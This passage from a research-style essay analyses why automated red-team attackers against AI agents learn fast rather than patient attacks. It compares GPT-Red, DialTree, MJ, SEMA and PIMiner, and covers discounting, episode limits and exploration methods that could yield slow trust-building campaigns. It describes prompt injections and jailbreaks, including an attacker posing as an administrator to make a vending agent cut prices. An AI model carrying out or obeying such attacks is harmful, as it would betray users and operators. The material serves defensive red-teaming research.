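Unlike Axelrod and Iliev's target, the defender in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) plans its own moves, as the attacker does. The two compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by paying a fixed cost, but neither sees the other's moves, and each learns who had control only by making a move. A player's score is the fraction of time it holds the resource minus its average spending on moves. Researchers still use the game, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends it to insiders.

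The score is a long-run average with no discount. Van Dijk and colleagues considered adding one but left it out for simplicity. An attacker who delays therefore loses only the time during which the defender has control.

Suppose the defender resets the resource at random moments, at an average rate of λ per step, and the attacker retakes it every δ steps. Each retake subtracts k from the attacker's score. The attacker's average score per step is (1−e^(−λδ))/(λδ) − k/δ, where the first term is the share of time it controls the resource. The score is highest when e^(−λδ)·(1+λδ) = 1−λk.

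*QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) gives solutions for a defender that resets once every 100 steps on average. If each move cancels the gain from 10 steps of control, the attacker should move every 53 steps. If it cancels the gain from 90, the attacker should move every 389, and at 100 or more it should give up. Attackers should therefore wait longer when each move cancels more of their gains, and frequent resets can drive them away altogether. Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make resets easy, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can restore from a clean copy. Operators of many AI agents can already reset them with almost no effort by wiping the conversation.

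The game also shows that a short-sighted attacker can wait too long. In one of van Dijk and colleagues' examples, the defender usually waits 1,000 time units between resets, but one time in a hundred it waits only 1. A greedy attacker, which plans only as far as its own next move, waits for the usual reset. An attacker that also checks just after time 1 does better, because it occasionally avoids losing control for almost 1,000 units.

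Oakley and Oprea trained a player by reinforcement learning and proved that it learns the best timing against a defender with a regular schedule even when the discount factor γ is 0. The player did worse in some settings at γ = 0.8. With no random exploration, 19 of 50 runs at γ = 0.8 fell clearly short of the best score, and none did at γ = 0.

Oakley and Oprea designed the reward so that even a player that ignores future rewards can learn when to wait. The player receives the estimated value of a takeover as soon as it makes one, and it is penalized for moving when it already has control, so waiting is then the best choice even for the next step. The same should hold for attacks on agents. An attacker rewarded for each bit of trust it gained might build trust despite a heavy discount, but one rewarded only for the final harm would need a γ close to 1 to do so.

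FlipIt resembles long-term espionage such as BRICKSTORM more than it resembles a saved-up attack. In FlipIt, every moment of control has the same value, so the attacker has no reason to wait until the agent handles a large payment. Control is also all or nothing, whereas one false entry in an agent's memory might affect only a few of its tasks. FlipIt's assumption that a reset gives the defender everything back fits agents worst. Wiping an agent's conversation doesn't remove a malicious email from the user's inbox or erase a reputation that the attacker has earned on a public website.

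### Why developers shorten the horizon on purpose

Planning over a short horizon can make a learning system perform better, even by a long-term standard. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors that people often treat as one: the evaluation factor, which defines good performance, and the guidance factor, which the system uses to plan. In red teaming, the evaluation factor corresponds to the real attacker's discount and the guidance factor to the automated attacker's, and a red team may deliberately set the two apart.

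Jiang and colleagues study a planner that has only limited data on how its environment responds to its actions. It builds an estimated version of the environment and finds the best plan there. With a long horizon, errors in the estimate accumulate over more steps. The planner also has more plans to choose from, and some look good only by luck. This is overfitting, as when a complicated curve passes through every point in a small data set but predicts new points badly.

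They measure the problem by counting the plans that are optimal in at least one environment with the same rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, ignoring ties, and it always takes the largest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises. In their experiments, which used problems with ten situations and two possible actions in each, the number reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans.

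Jiang and colleagues' upper limit on the planner's loss has two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which disappears as the guidance factor γ approaches the evaluation factor. The second is the loss from relying on a poor estimate, which grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−γ)². Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the second part at least 25 times as large. Because this part shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, cancelling the increase would take at least 625 times as much data. These are worst-case figures, but the experiments followed the same pattern. With every plan judged at an evaluation factor of 0.99, a smaller guidance factor could give better results when data were scarce, and the best guidance factor rose as the amount of data grew.

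The mathematics covers small problems with a known list of situations, which is far from a language model attacking another language model, but the reasoning still seems relevant. An attacker that has seen thousands of replies to single messages but only a few long interactions will predict poorly what the defender does at step 200. Its long-term plans could be mostly guesswork, and a shorter horizon might help it find more attacks that work.

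How much a planner loses by using a short horizon depends on how much its early actions change later situations. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines this loss for a planner with an accurate model of its environment. If actions have no effect on later situations, a planner loses nothing by looking only at the next reward. A patient attack is close to the opposite extreme, because its early actions are worthwhile only for the situation they create. Lefebvre and Durand, who build on Jiang, Singh and Tewari's work, also find support for short horizons when a planner sees only part of its environment, and an attacker usually cannot see an agent's memory. Planning ahead may therefore be hard to do well in the same problems where it matters most for an attacker.

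A developer can get a patient attacker without setting γ to 1. In any problem with a finite number of situations and actions, the best plan stops changing once γ is above a certain value, which Lefebvre and Durand call the Blackwell discount factor. In the example of the two attacks, that value is the break-even point, 0.988.

### What a time limit teaches

Time limits can also distort what a system learns about the steps within the limit. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks that are limited only for convenience in training. Most attacks on agents belong to the second type, since nothing stops a real attacker after 100 turns.

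A system that can observe how much time is left in an episode may take more risks towards the end. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could in a fixed time. When its input included the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, because a fall after the deadline carried no penalty. An automated attacker that can identify its last turn has a similar incentive to stop hiding, because after that turn it can earn no more rewards and gains nothing from staying undiscovered.

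A different distortion arises when the learning method treats the time limit as a real ending and assigns zero value to whatever would have come after it. An attacker that has just earned an agent's trust when the episode stops gets no credit for it, even if that trust would have been useful on the next turn.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other worth 20. Each move deducted 1 point, and every episode ended after three steps or on reaching a goal. The standard system always headed for the nearest goal, even if it was too far away to reach in time. They then had the system add its own estimate of its current position's value when time ran out, a technique called bootstrapping. With this change, it learned to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere on the grid, although episodes still lasted at most three steps. With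 the same correction, the one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of 200.

Short episodes therefore don't have to produce a short-sighted attacker, but bootstrapping works only if the estimates are reliable. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions so that a system encounters enough of its environment. In the grid, some episodes began next to a goal, and knowledge of the goal's value could spread to more distant squares. If every attack on an agent starts with a stranger's first message and stops after a few turns, the attacker never learns the value of a trusted position.

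Some training methods also have no value estimate to add. *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of them, GRPO, to train attackers that converse over several turns. The paper sets γ to 1, which removes the discount but not the cut-off after the final turn.

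## The time limits and discount factors automated attackers use

Automated attackers built on language models favour fast attacks mainly because their episodes are short and the target keeps no memory between episodes, rather than because of discounting. At least four of the seven compared below do not discount later turns at all. In the largest system, the attacker usually cannot choose when to attack. Older programs that attack simulated computer networks, by contrast, can have thousands of steps per episode but a discount so heavy that almost none of them count.

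### Seven attackers compared

Three of the seven attackers plant prompt injections in content that an agent reads: GPT-Red, OpenAI's Atlas attacker and PIMiner (the search-based system in *Agent Against Agent*). The other four attempt jailbreaks, which means they talk to a model directly and try to get harmful help that it should refuse.

One of the jailbreak attackers is MJ, from Park and colleagues. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025, *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*) trained another, DialTree, which tries several continuations of a conversation at every turn. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026, *SEMA*) trained an attacker that writes all its messages before the conversation begins. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Jailbreak-R1*) trained one that sends only a single message.

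| System | Date | Attacker turns allowed | Discount factor (γ) | When the reward arrives | What the target keeps between episodes | Cost of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | 2026 | Usually one; several in some exercises | Not stated | After the final attack | Nothing | Not stated |
| Atlas attacker | 2025 | One planted input, after trial runs in a simulator | Not stated | Late, after the agent has acted | Not stated | Not stated |
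| MJ | 2026 | 5 | 1 | After every turn | Nothing | None |
| DialTree | 2025 | 5 | No discount in the objective | Once per conversation | Nothing | None in training; a cap on queries in testing |
| SEMA | 2026 | Up to 10 in a comparison of limits | No discount in the objective | After the last reply | Nothing | None |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 2025 | 1 | No discount in the objective | After the only reply | Nothing | None |
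| PIMiner | 2026 | About 10 tries at one injection | Does not apply | No reward; it learns after each try whether the attack worked | Nothing, though the attacker keeps notes | Not stated |

In these systems, an attack that the target notices and rejects usually fails, but the attacker loses only that attempt. It has no long-held access or reputation to protect, and the next episode starts as if the detection had not happened.

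### Why γ hardly matters over five turns

With γ = 0.99, a reward on turn 5 is worth 96% of the same reward on turn 1. A discount alone would make an attacker prefer a reward on turn 1 to one ten times as large on turn 5 only if γ were below about 0.56. Lowering MJ's γ from 1 to 0.99 would therefore barely change its choices. MJ cannot carry out a campaign that needs 50 turns at any γ.

Park and colleagues chose γ = 1 because a discount would have made the effect of their training method harder to isolate, not because they wanted a patient attacker. They leave much longer conversations to later research.

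An attacker can also favour speed without any discount. MJ receives a score after every reply and maximises the total. If the score is 0 until the target gives in and 1 on every turn from then on, an attacker that breaks through on turn 2 of a five-turn conversation earns 4 in total, while one that breaks through on turn 5 earns 1. In Park and colleagues' tests, MJ's successful attacks first broke through on turn 1.67 on average, compared with 3.06 for their reproduction of SEMA, which earns a reward only for the last reply.

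The difference in rewards probably explains part of that gap, but the two attackers also used different underlying models, and SEMA cannot see the target's replies. The gap also depends on which judge determines success. With another automated judge, the averages were 1.43 and 1.56. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an unusually resistant target, SEMA succeeded earlier than MJ according to all three judges.

DialTree's reward does not favor faster attacks. It is 1 if any reply in the conversation is harmful enough and 0 otherwise, so a success on turn 5 counts as much as one on turn 1. But because every success earns the same reward, waiting is worthwhile only when it makes success more likely. In the earlier example, by contrast, the slow attack was worth waiting for because its reward was ten times as large as the fast one's. GPT-Red's prompt-injection exercises also reward only success or failure,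 so GPT-Red could not earn a larger reward for a success by delaying it.

SEMA is the best evidence that a little patience can emerge under these limits. Its attacker may write a script of any length up to the limit, even a single message, and the reward for harmful content depends only on the last reply. When Feng and colleagues compared limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns, the attacker's success rose with the limit up to 7 turns and fell at 10. In one of their examples, the early messages ask general questions, and the last message looks innocent on its own.

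SEMA's attacker thus learned to spend several unrewarded turns on preparation. Feng and colleagues suspect that the attacker in this comparison, a small model, could not reliably write good ten-turn scripts. The amount of text in the scripts rose and fell with the success rate, so some of the benefit may come from longer scripts rather than more turns. The attacker also gives up nothing by preparing and doesn't risk losing an established position, which makes this kind of patience much easier than Jia Tan's.

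### GPT-Red attacks once, at a fixed point

GPT-Red's threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker can see and do, is narrow. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files in one run of the defender. For example, it might replace one search result or edit a market report the agent has downloaded. It cannot change privileged files, such as the file holding a user's standing instructions for the agent.

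OpenAI trains GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and its defenders learn at the same time by competing. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training system selects a conversation, a set of starting files and a defender.
2. It selects the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to delete a directory.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one.
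4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, which earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

The second step fixes the time of the attack before GPT-Red acts, so GPT-Red cannot pass up one tool response and wait for a more valuable one. The next round has its own conversation and files, so any trust an attack built is lost. Because GPT-Red makes only one real attack and never chooses between attacking now and attacking next month, a discount could at most encourage it to submit after fewer trials.

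This design gives OpenAI plenty of realistic attack exercises, because it reuses the huge variety of tasks the company already has for training its models and interrupts the defender partway through. But each exercise is only as long as the task it came from. Simulating a slow campaign would require a series of linked tasks in which memory, accounts or reputations carried over.

OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders to make its attacks more varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. This makes the content of the attacks more diverse but doesn't change their timing.

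The exercises with several turns give GPT-Red more room. In some jailbreak exercises, it can steer the conversation for a while before making the harmful request. GPT-Red has trained less on these, but Wallace and colleagues plan to broaden this part of the training. The premise that waiting is worthless to the attacker therefore holds for GPT-Red's single-insertion exercises, but not for everything it does.

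### What the result of under 4% covers

The attack success rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6 comes from a recreation of the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red attacked the model using trial queries and a full set of tools, and OpenAI averaged the success rate over GPT-Red's attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports similar figures from an August 2026 update to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Indirect attacks, which arrive through content that the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol.

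This test was demanding in some ways. GPT-Red found more working attacks against an older model, GPT-5.1, than the human competitors had. The test also left out the protections that OpenAI builds around the model, so Wallace and colleagues expect it to overstate how often real attackers would succeed. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, none worked.

But the rate depends heavily on which attacks go into the test. OpenAI kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of GPT-5.6's training. On these tests the model resisted, on average, from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Some of the attacks therefore worked far more than 4% of the time, even though none was part of a long campaign.

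The exercise does not let an attacker help the agent for a few sessions first, plant something in its memory, or wait for a better moment. GPT-5.6 may resist such attackers just as well, but the figure of under 4% is not evidence either way.

### Hundreds of steps after one planted input

OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas is an apparent counterexample to the claim about patience. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train it partly because the method suits rare, delayed rewards. The harmful tasks OpenAI had in mind, such as sending emails or making bank transactions, take an agent many steps. The trained attacker produced workflows of up to hundreds of steps and found strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

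The attacker prepares these workflows in a simulator. It drafts an injection. The simulator then plays out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version.

But the defender takes all of the hundreds of steps that follow, so the attacker has no second turn in which to use any trust it had earned or change its plan.

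The long workflows still suggest that any discount OpenAI used was weak or applied only to the attacker's own turns. If the reward had been discounted at γ = 0.95 for every defender step, harm that took 200 steps would have kept less than 0.004% of its value, and the attacker would have learned to prefer harm that the agent could do quickly. OpenAI has therefore shown that an automated attacker can learn from a late reward, but the training never tested whether it would give up an early reward to get a larger one later.

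GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine is closer to a case where patience could help. An AI agent ran the machine in OpenAI's office, where it talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock and set prices, so a regular customer might have earned its trust over several weeks. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. In the published example, it posed as a trusted administrator. Because a quick attack worked, the test could not show whether GPT-Red would have tried a slow one if the agent had resisted.

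### Other pressures towards speed

Common ways of saving computing power also push automated attackers toward quick attacks. DialTree stops extending a conversation as soon as the target complies, and PIMiner stops working on a case after its first success. As a result, neither explores what it could have gained by keeping quiet and using its position later.

DialTree also discards conversations that have drifted from the attacker's goal, so the search doesn't continue ones that lead nowhere. But early trust-building is often off topic on purpose, so a strict filter would remove the kind of honest help that made the later attack in *The Long Con on the Web* much more effective.

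Cost is another reason to keep attacks short. Each piece of text in PIMiner's memory adds to the cost of every later try, so *Agent Against Agent* recommends compact summaries and few tries. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning can take tens of thousands of queries to the target, and few research groups could afford it if each query became a campaign of several hundred turns.

Short attacks also work well enough to publish. DialTree averaged an 81.5% success rate across 12 models, with at most five turns per conversation. MJ averaged about 98% across four smaller models when it had three conversations of up to five turns per case. Researchers who get such results have little reason to run 50-turn conversations. The usual comparisons between attackers also favour speed. Guo, Shi and colleagues, for instance, measure an attacker's efficiency by how many attempts it needs to succeed,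 up to five.

DialTree's training formula can itself add a slight bias toward shorter attacks among those that succeed. It divides each conversation's contribution by its length in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. If two successful conversations earn the same credit but one is twice as long, each token in the longer one gets half as much reinforcement. The division also makes the penalty per token smaller for long failures, so the overall effect need not favour short attacks.

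The query limit in DialTree's tests is a crude way to represent detection. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues imposed it because companies may block customers who send too many requests or repeatedly trigger safety warnings. A real attacker could respond by spreading its requests over several weeks. But the limit treats a hundred requests in one minute the same as a hundred in a year, so the automated attacker has no reason to slow down.

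After each set of attacks, PIMiner records which strategies worked, where they failed and which models they suit. It uses these notes against new targets, so it improves over time. Its individual attacks remain short because it carries over knowledge, not access to a target or a relationship with one.

### Network simulators can have the opposite problem

Researchers have also trained automated attackers to move from machine to machine in simulated computer networks. These programs show what happens when discounting is the main limit, but their settings are not evidence about GPT-Red because the attackers do not target AI agents.

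A well-known example is CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released as open-source software in *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021). One of its benchmark notebooks allows up to 9,000 steps per episode. One of the attackers there uses tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Its discount factor γ is 0.015, which gives a planning horizon of just over one step. A reward one step away has to be about 67 times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same, and a reward two steps away has to be more than 4,000 times as large.

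*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) used the same attacker with the same γ and 5,000 steps. Such a short-sighted attacker can still make progress because the simulator rewards it for exploiting individual machines along the way. Oakley and Oprea's player could succeed at γ = 0 for a similar reason. But the CyberBattleSim attacker has almost no incentive to make a move whose only benefit comes much later.

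Other papers use very different values. *CyGym* (2025), a simulator in which attacker and defender both learn, uses γ = 0.99 but ends each episode after 30 steps. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) uses γ = 0.9 and stops the attacker after 25 actions, although reaching the goal takes at least 5 successful actions. The table compares a reward at step 5 with a reward at the last step of an episode.

| Study | Steps per episode | γ | How much larger the last-step reward must be to match the one at step 5 |
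|---|---|---|---|
| *CyGym* | 30 | 0.99 | 1.3 times |
| *Catch Me If You Can* | 25 | 0.9 | 8.2 times |
| *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* | 5,000 | 0.015 | No realistic reward is large enough |
| Microsoft's benchmark notebook | 9,000 | 0.015 | No realistic reward is large enough |

Raising the discount factor γ might make the CyberBattleSim attacker more patient, because it already has thousands of steps. The same change would do little in *CyGym*, where episodes end too soon, and would not affect GPT-Red's choice of when to attack. Time limits can also apply to training. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) set γ to 0.99 but gave each attacker only two minutes to train, partly because a commercial user would care how quickly the attacker found a way in.

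CyberBattleSim's benchmark rewards speed in another way. In Microsoft's *Benchmark on baseline agent implementations*, the game ends once the attacker owns every machine, and fewer steps count as a better result. The fastest attacker misses some rewards because it ends the game before collecting them. Holding access for years, as Volt Typhoon did, would bring no advantage in this game.

Some network simulators represent the risk of discovery. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* has no active defender but penalises the attacker for touching decoys. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) extended CyberBattleSim so that researchers can train defenders as well as attackers. C-CyberBattleSim's documentation page *Threat Models and Reward Function* describes a bonus for evading defences and penalties for blocked connections, wasted moves and losing the episode. The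 bonus gives the attacker a reason to hide, but the page lists no separate penalty for detection, so the attacker may lose little if it is caught.

### More attempts in system cards

System cards increasingly report what happens when an attacker can try many times. According to VentureBeat, the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

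If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a success rate of about 79% after eight attempts. It took around 200, which suggests that the model fails quickly in some test cases and is very hard to attack in others. A slow attack might succeed in some of those harder cases, but more retries of the same type cannot show whether it would.

Later models resist repeated attempts much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate across 19 scenarios of 0.1% for one attempt and still close to zero after 100. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These results show greater resistance to retries, but retrying doesn't let an attacker earn trust unless the agent remembers the earlier attempts.

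Anthropic also lists a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, among its tests of prompt injection. Human participants can plan further ahead than an attacker limited to five turns, but once they find a working attack, they have good reason to report it before somebody else does.

OpenAI has also begun to report on longer interactions. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This is relevant progress, but it concerns jailbreaks rather than instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. How much it shows about patient attackers depends on who takes the extra steps and what the model remembers.

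## Why training seldom discovers slow campaigns

An automated attacker could have thousands of turns per episode, no discounting of later rewards and a large reward for a slow attack, and still learn only fast ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a reward when the attacker tried it. If no attempt ever completes a slow campaign, the size of its reward makes no difference. This problem is severe for an attacker that starts from random play and smaller for a language model, which has already learned what a long campaign looks like. But even a language model can converge on fast exploits that work.

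### A lock with one right combination

A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each step offers ten actions, only one of which is right, and the lock opens only if every step is right. Random play opens a 5-step lock about once in 10⁵ tries and a 20-step lock about once in 10²⁰. At a million tries per second, the 20-step lock would take about three million years to open. Raising the discount factor increases the value of an eventual success but doesn't make random play any more likely to produce one.

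Now suppose the lock clicks after each right action, and the learner can go back to the furthest point it has reached. The learner then needs about 10 tries to find each new action, so 20 steps take about 200 tries. Without the click, it can't tell which points are worth returning to. If it can't return reliably, it wastes most of its tries repeating steps it has already solved.

A better search algorithm does not always help. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any learning algorithm there is an environment in which it must try about half of all possible action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ sequences.

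A slow attack on an AI agent can produce some signs of progress before it succeeds, such as a merged patch, a new permission or a saved entry in the agent's memory, but growing trust usually produces none. An attacker whose only feedback is whether the final harm occurred receives no signal of partial progress.

### How a fast exploit ends the search

The search gets harder when a smaller reward is available sooner. Suppose an attacker can send ten kinds of message on each turn. One is a fast exploit that earns 1 and ends the episode. Another builds trust, and after five turns of sending it, one of the ten messages becomes a damaging attack that earns 10. Any other message gets the attacker blocked. Random play finds the fast exploit on the first turn in one episode out of ten, but completes the slow campaign in only one out of a million.

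MJ and DialTree, two of the jailbreak attackers described earlier, learn on-policy, meaning from attempts that their current policy generates. In this example, an on-policy attacker would soon use the fast exploit almost every time. If it uses the exploit in 99% of episodes and divides the rest evenly among the other nine messages, it starts by building trust in about 0.1% of episodes instead of 10%. The slow campaign then occurs about once in 90 million episodes.

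The few episodes that start with trust-building also tend to get low rewards. An attacker that builds trust once and then plays at random gets about 0.11 on average, compared with 1 for the fast exploit. Training therefore discourages the first step of a plan that is worth ten times as much as the fast exploit.

MJ and DialTree use versions of GRPO, a training method that compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. MJ's groups contain ten attempts. If a slow campaign succeeded once per million episodes, about one group in 100,000 would contain a success. If all ten attempts use the fast exploit and earn the same reward, none is above average, and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

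### What game-playing programs showed

Researchers worked on this problem for years using old Atari games. Their main test case was Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first reward. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed two failures for the poor results of earlier programs. The programs lost track of promising places they had visited, and their random exploratory moves stopped them from getting back. The algorithm that Ecoffet and colleagues built, Go-Explore, repeats four steps:

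1. Choose a promising situation from an archive of those reached so far.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, with the best route to each.

A second stage trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably in a less predictable version of the game. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the previous best program and 4,753 for the average human.

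Information about what matters in the game helped even more. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, reported an average of 666,474 points with such information. In the later version, the archive recorded the player's room, position, level and keys, and the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The remaining obstacle was a default time limit of 400,000 frames, and without it one trained player frequently passed 40 million.

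Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, did not find any rewards in a billion frames. Neither did an algorithm that gave the robot a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

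A red team could use the same idea by saving a simulated agent's conversation, files and memory after each session and restarting from the most promising point. DialTree does this on a small scale by continuing one conversation in several ways. Guo and colleagues found that this branching raised its success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. But the branches last only one short conversation, and when there are too many, DialTree chooses at random which to keep.

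Promising points are also harder to recognise in a conversation than in a game. Go-Explore treats similar-looking screens as the same situation. Some recent methods for training language-model agents, including GiGPO (2025) and HGPO (2026), likewise compare attempts that pass through matching situations. Park and colleagues argue that such matches are hard to find in open-ended text. Permissions and memory entries may be easier to compare than whole conversations, which would make some slow campaigns easier to search for than others.

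Another Atari program, Agent57, used more than one level of patience. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) distinguish exploration from credit assignment. The game Skiing illustrates credit assignment. The reward comes only at the end and depends on total time, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so an early mistake affects a much later reward.

Agent57 trains 32 policies, each with its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight on a novelty bonus. By the usual rule of thumb, their planning horizons run from 100 to 10,000 steps. A controller picks one policy for each episode and increasingly picks those with the highest undiscounted scores. Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the benchmark, although Ecoffet and colleagues note that its test conditions were easier than the community's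 standard.

Developers of red teams could also train attackers with several discount factors and use a controller to choose among them by score, as Agent57 does. But the controller would not learn to favour a patient policy until that policy had scored well. Agent57 relies on a novelty bonus to find that first success.

### When a late reward is easy to learn from

A long delay does not always make a reward hard to find. Laidlaw and colleagues define an "effective horizon", which is roughly how many steps ahead a learner must search exhaustively before random play is good enough to judge the results. They base it on a simple procedure. The learner tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one m times with random actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions per step, the effective horizon is:

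H = k + log_A(m)

Here k and m are the values that solve the task with the least practice. A task of T steps, with A possible actions at each step, then takes about T²·Aᴴ steps of practice. For a 20-step task with ten actions per step, that is 40,000 steps of practice if H is 2 and 4 × 10²² if H is 20.

The silent combination lock has an effective horizon about as long as the lock. Now suppose the lock still gives no feedback until the end, but then gives one point for every right action before the first mistake. The effective horizon is now short, even though the reward comes just as late. A try with the right first action scores at least 1 point and any other try scores 0, so the learner can find the first action in about 10 tries and move on to the second. An attacker scored only at the end could learn a long campaign in the same way, if the score reflected how far the attacker had got.

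Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 games and puzzles with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, a learner could play perfectly by choosing the action that would turn out best if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 but only 15 of the other 51. The trust-building example belongs to the harder group, because honest help followed by random messages is worth less than the fast exploit. But the environments were all deterministic, and the measure does not account for a learner's ability to apply what works in one situation to similar ones, a particular strength of language models.

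Developers can shorten the effective horizon by rewarding intermediate steps. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration...* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) does this for an attacker that faces trained defenders in a simulated company network. Each episode lasts 500 steps. The attacker earns 0.2 points for discovering a machine, 5 for gaining a user's access to it, 3 for gaining full control and 5 for causing damage.

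These rewards mark partial progress, but they also steer the attacker towards the campaign that the designers had in mind. None of them is given for staying hidden or lying dormant, so an attacker trained this way could learn a long sequence of steps without learning to wait.

### Which turn deserves the credit

Once an attacker has completed a slow campaign, the training algorithm still has to identify which turns helped. Basic GRPO gives every turn the same credit, based on the conversation's overall score, so a useless message in a successful conversation gets as much reinforcement as the message that made the attack succeed. A turn can even get credit for a reward the attacker had already earned.

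DC-GRPO, the method that Park and colleagues developed for MJ, assigns credit in three steps:

1. It compares the reward on each turn with the average reward on the same turn across the group. This is the turn's immediate credit.
2. It compares the total reward from all later turns with the group's average for those turns. This is the turn's future credit.
3. It adds the two, using either fixed weights or weights that adapt to how much the scores in the group vary.

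A harmless question that earns nothing itself can therefore still get credit if the conversation goes unusually well afterwards.

Park and colleagues' main comparison overstates the benefit of this method. SEMA's success rate was about 12 percentage points below MJ's, but SEMA used an older and smaller attacking model. A fairer test compared attackers that differed only in the kind of credit used to train them. The table shows their average success rates on the model they trained against and on three others.

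| Credit for each turn | Training target, one conversation | Other targets, one conversation | Training target, up to three conversations | Other targets, up to three conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last reply's score, shared by all turns | 84.1% | 84.2% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| DC-GRPO with fixed weights | 87.4% | 87.5% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| DC-GRPO with adaptive weights | 87.8% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 96.6% |

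Turn-by-turn credit added about three to four points when each case had one conversation, but almost nothing when each had three. A single final score is therefore nearly good enough over five turns.

Future credit mattered more. When Park and colleagues removed it from the fixed-weight version, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 90.6% on the training target and from 78.9% to 73.1% on a set of other targets that included the resistant model GPT-OSS-20B. But against GPT-OSS-20B alone, the attacker without future credit succeeded more often, at about 29% compared with 22%. Training on an easy target taught the attacker to prepare for later turns, but that skill did not carry over to this harder one.

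Credit assignment should matter much more in longer campaigns. If every turn contributes equally to the result, each accounts for a fifth of it in a five-turn campaign but only a hundredth in a 100-turn campaign. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts, so detecting an effect 20 times smaller takes about 400 times as many attempts. DialTree may already show the start of this problem. Its success rate rose as the turn limit increased from one to five, then fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to sparse, delayed rewards.

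### Choosing a strategy before the words

Making fewer, larger decisions also shortens the search. If each decision in the 20-step lock covered four steps, and the attacker could carry out its decisions reliably, it would need only five right choices. With ten options for each, random play would succeed once in 10⁵ tries instead of once in 10²⁰.

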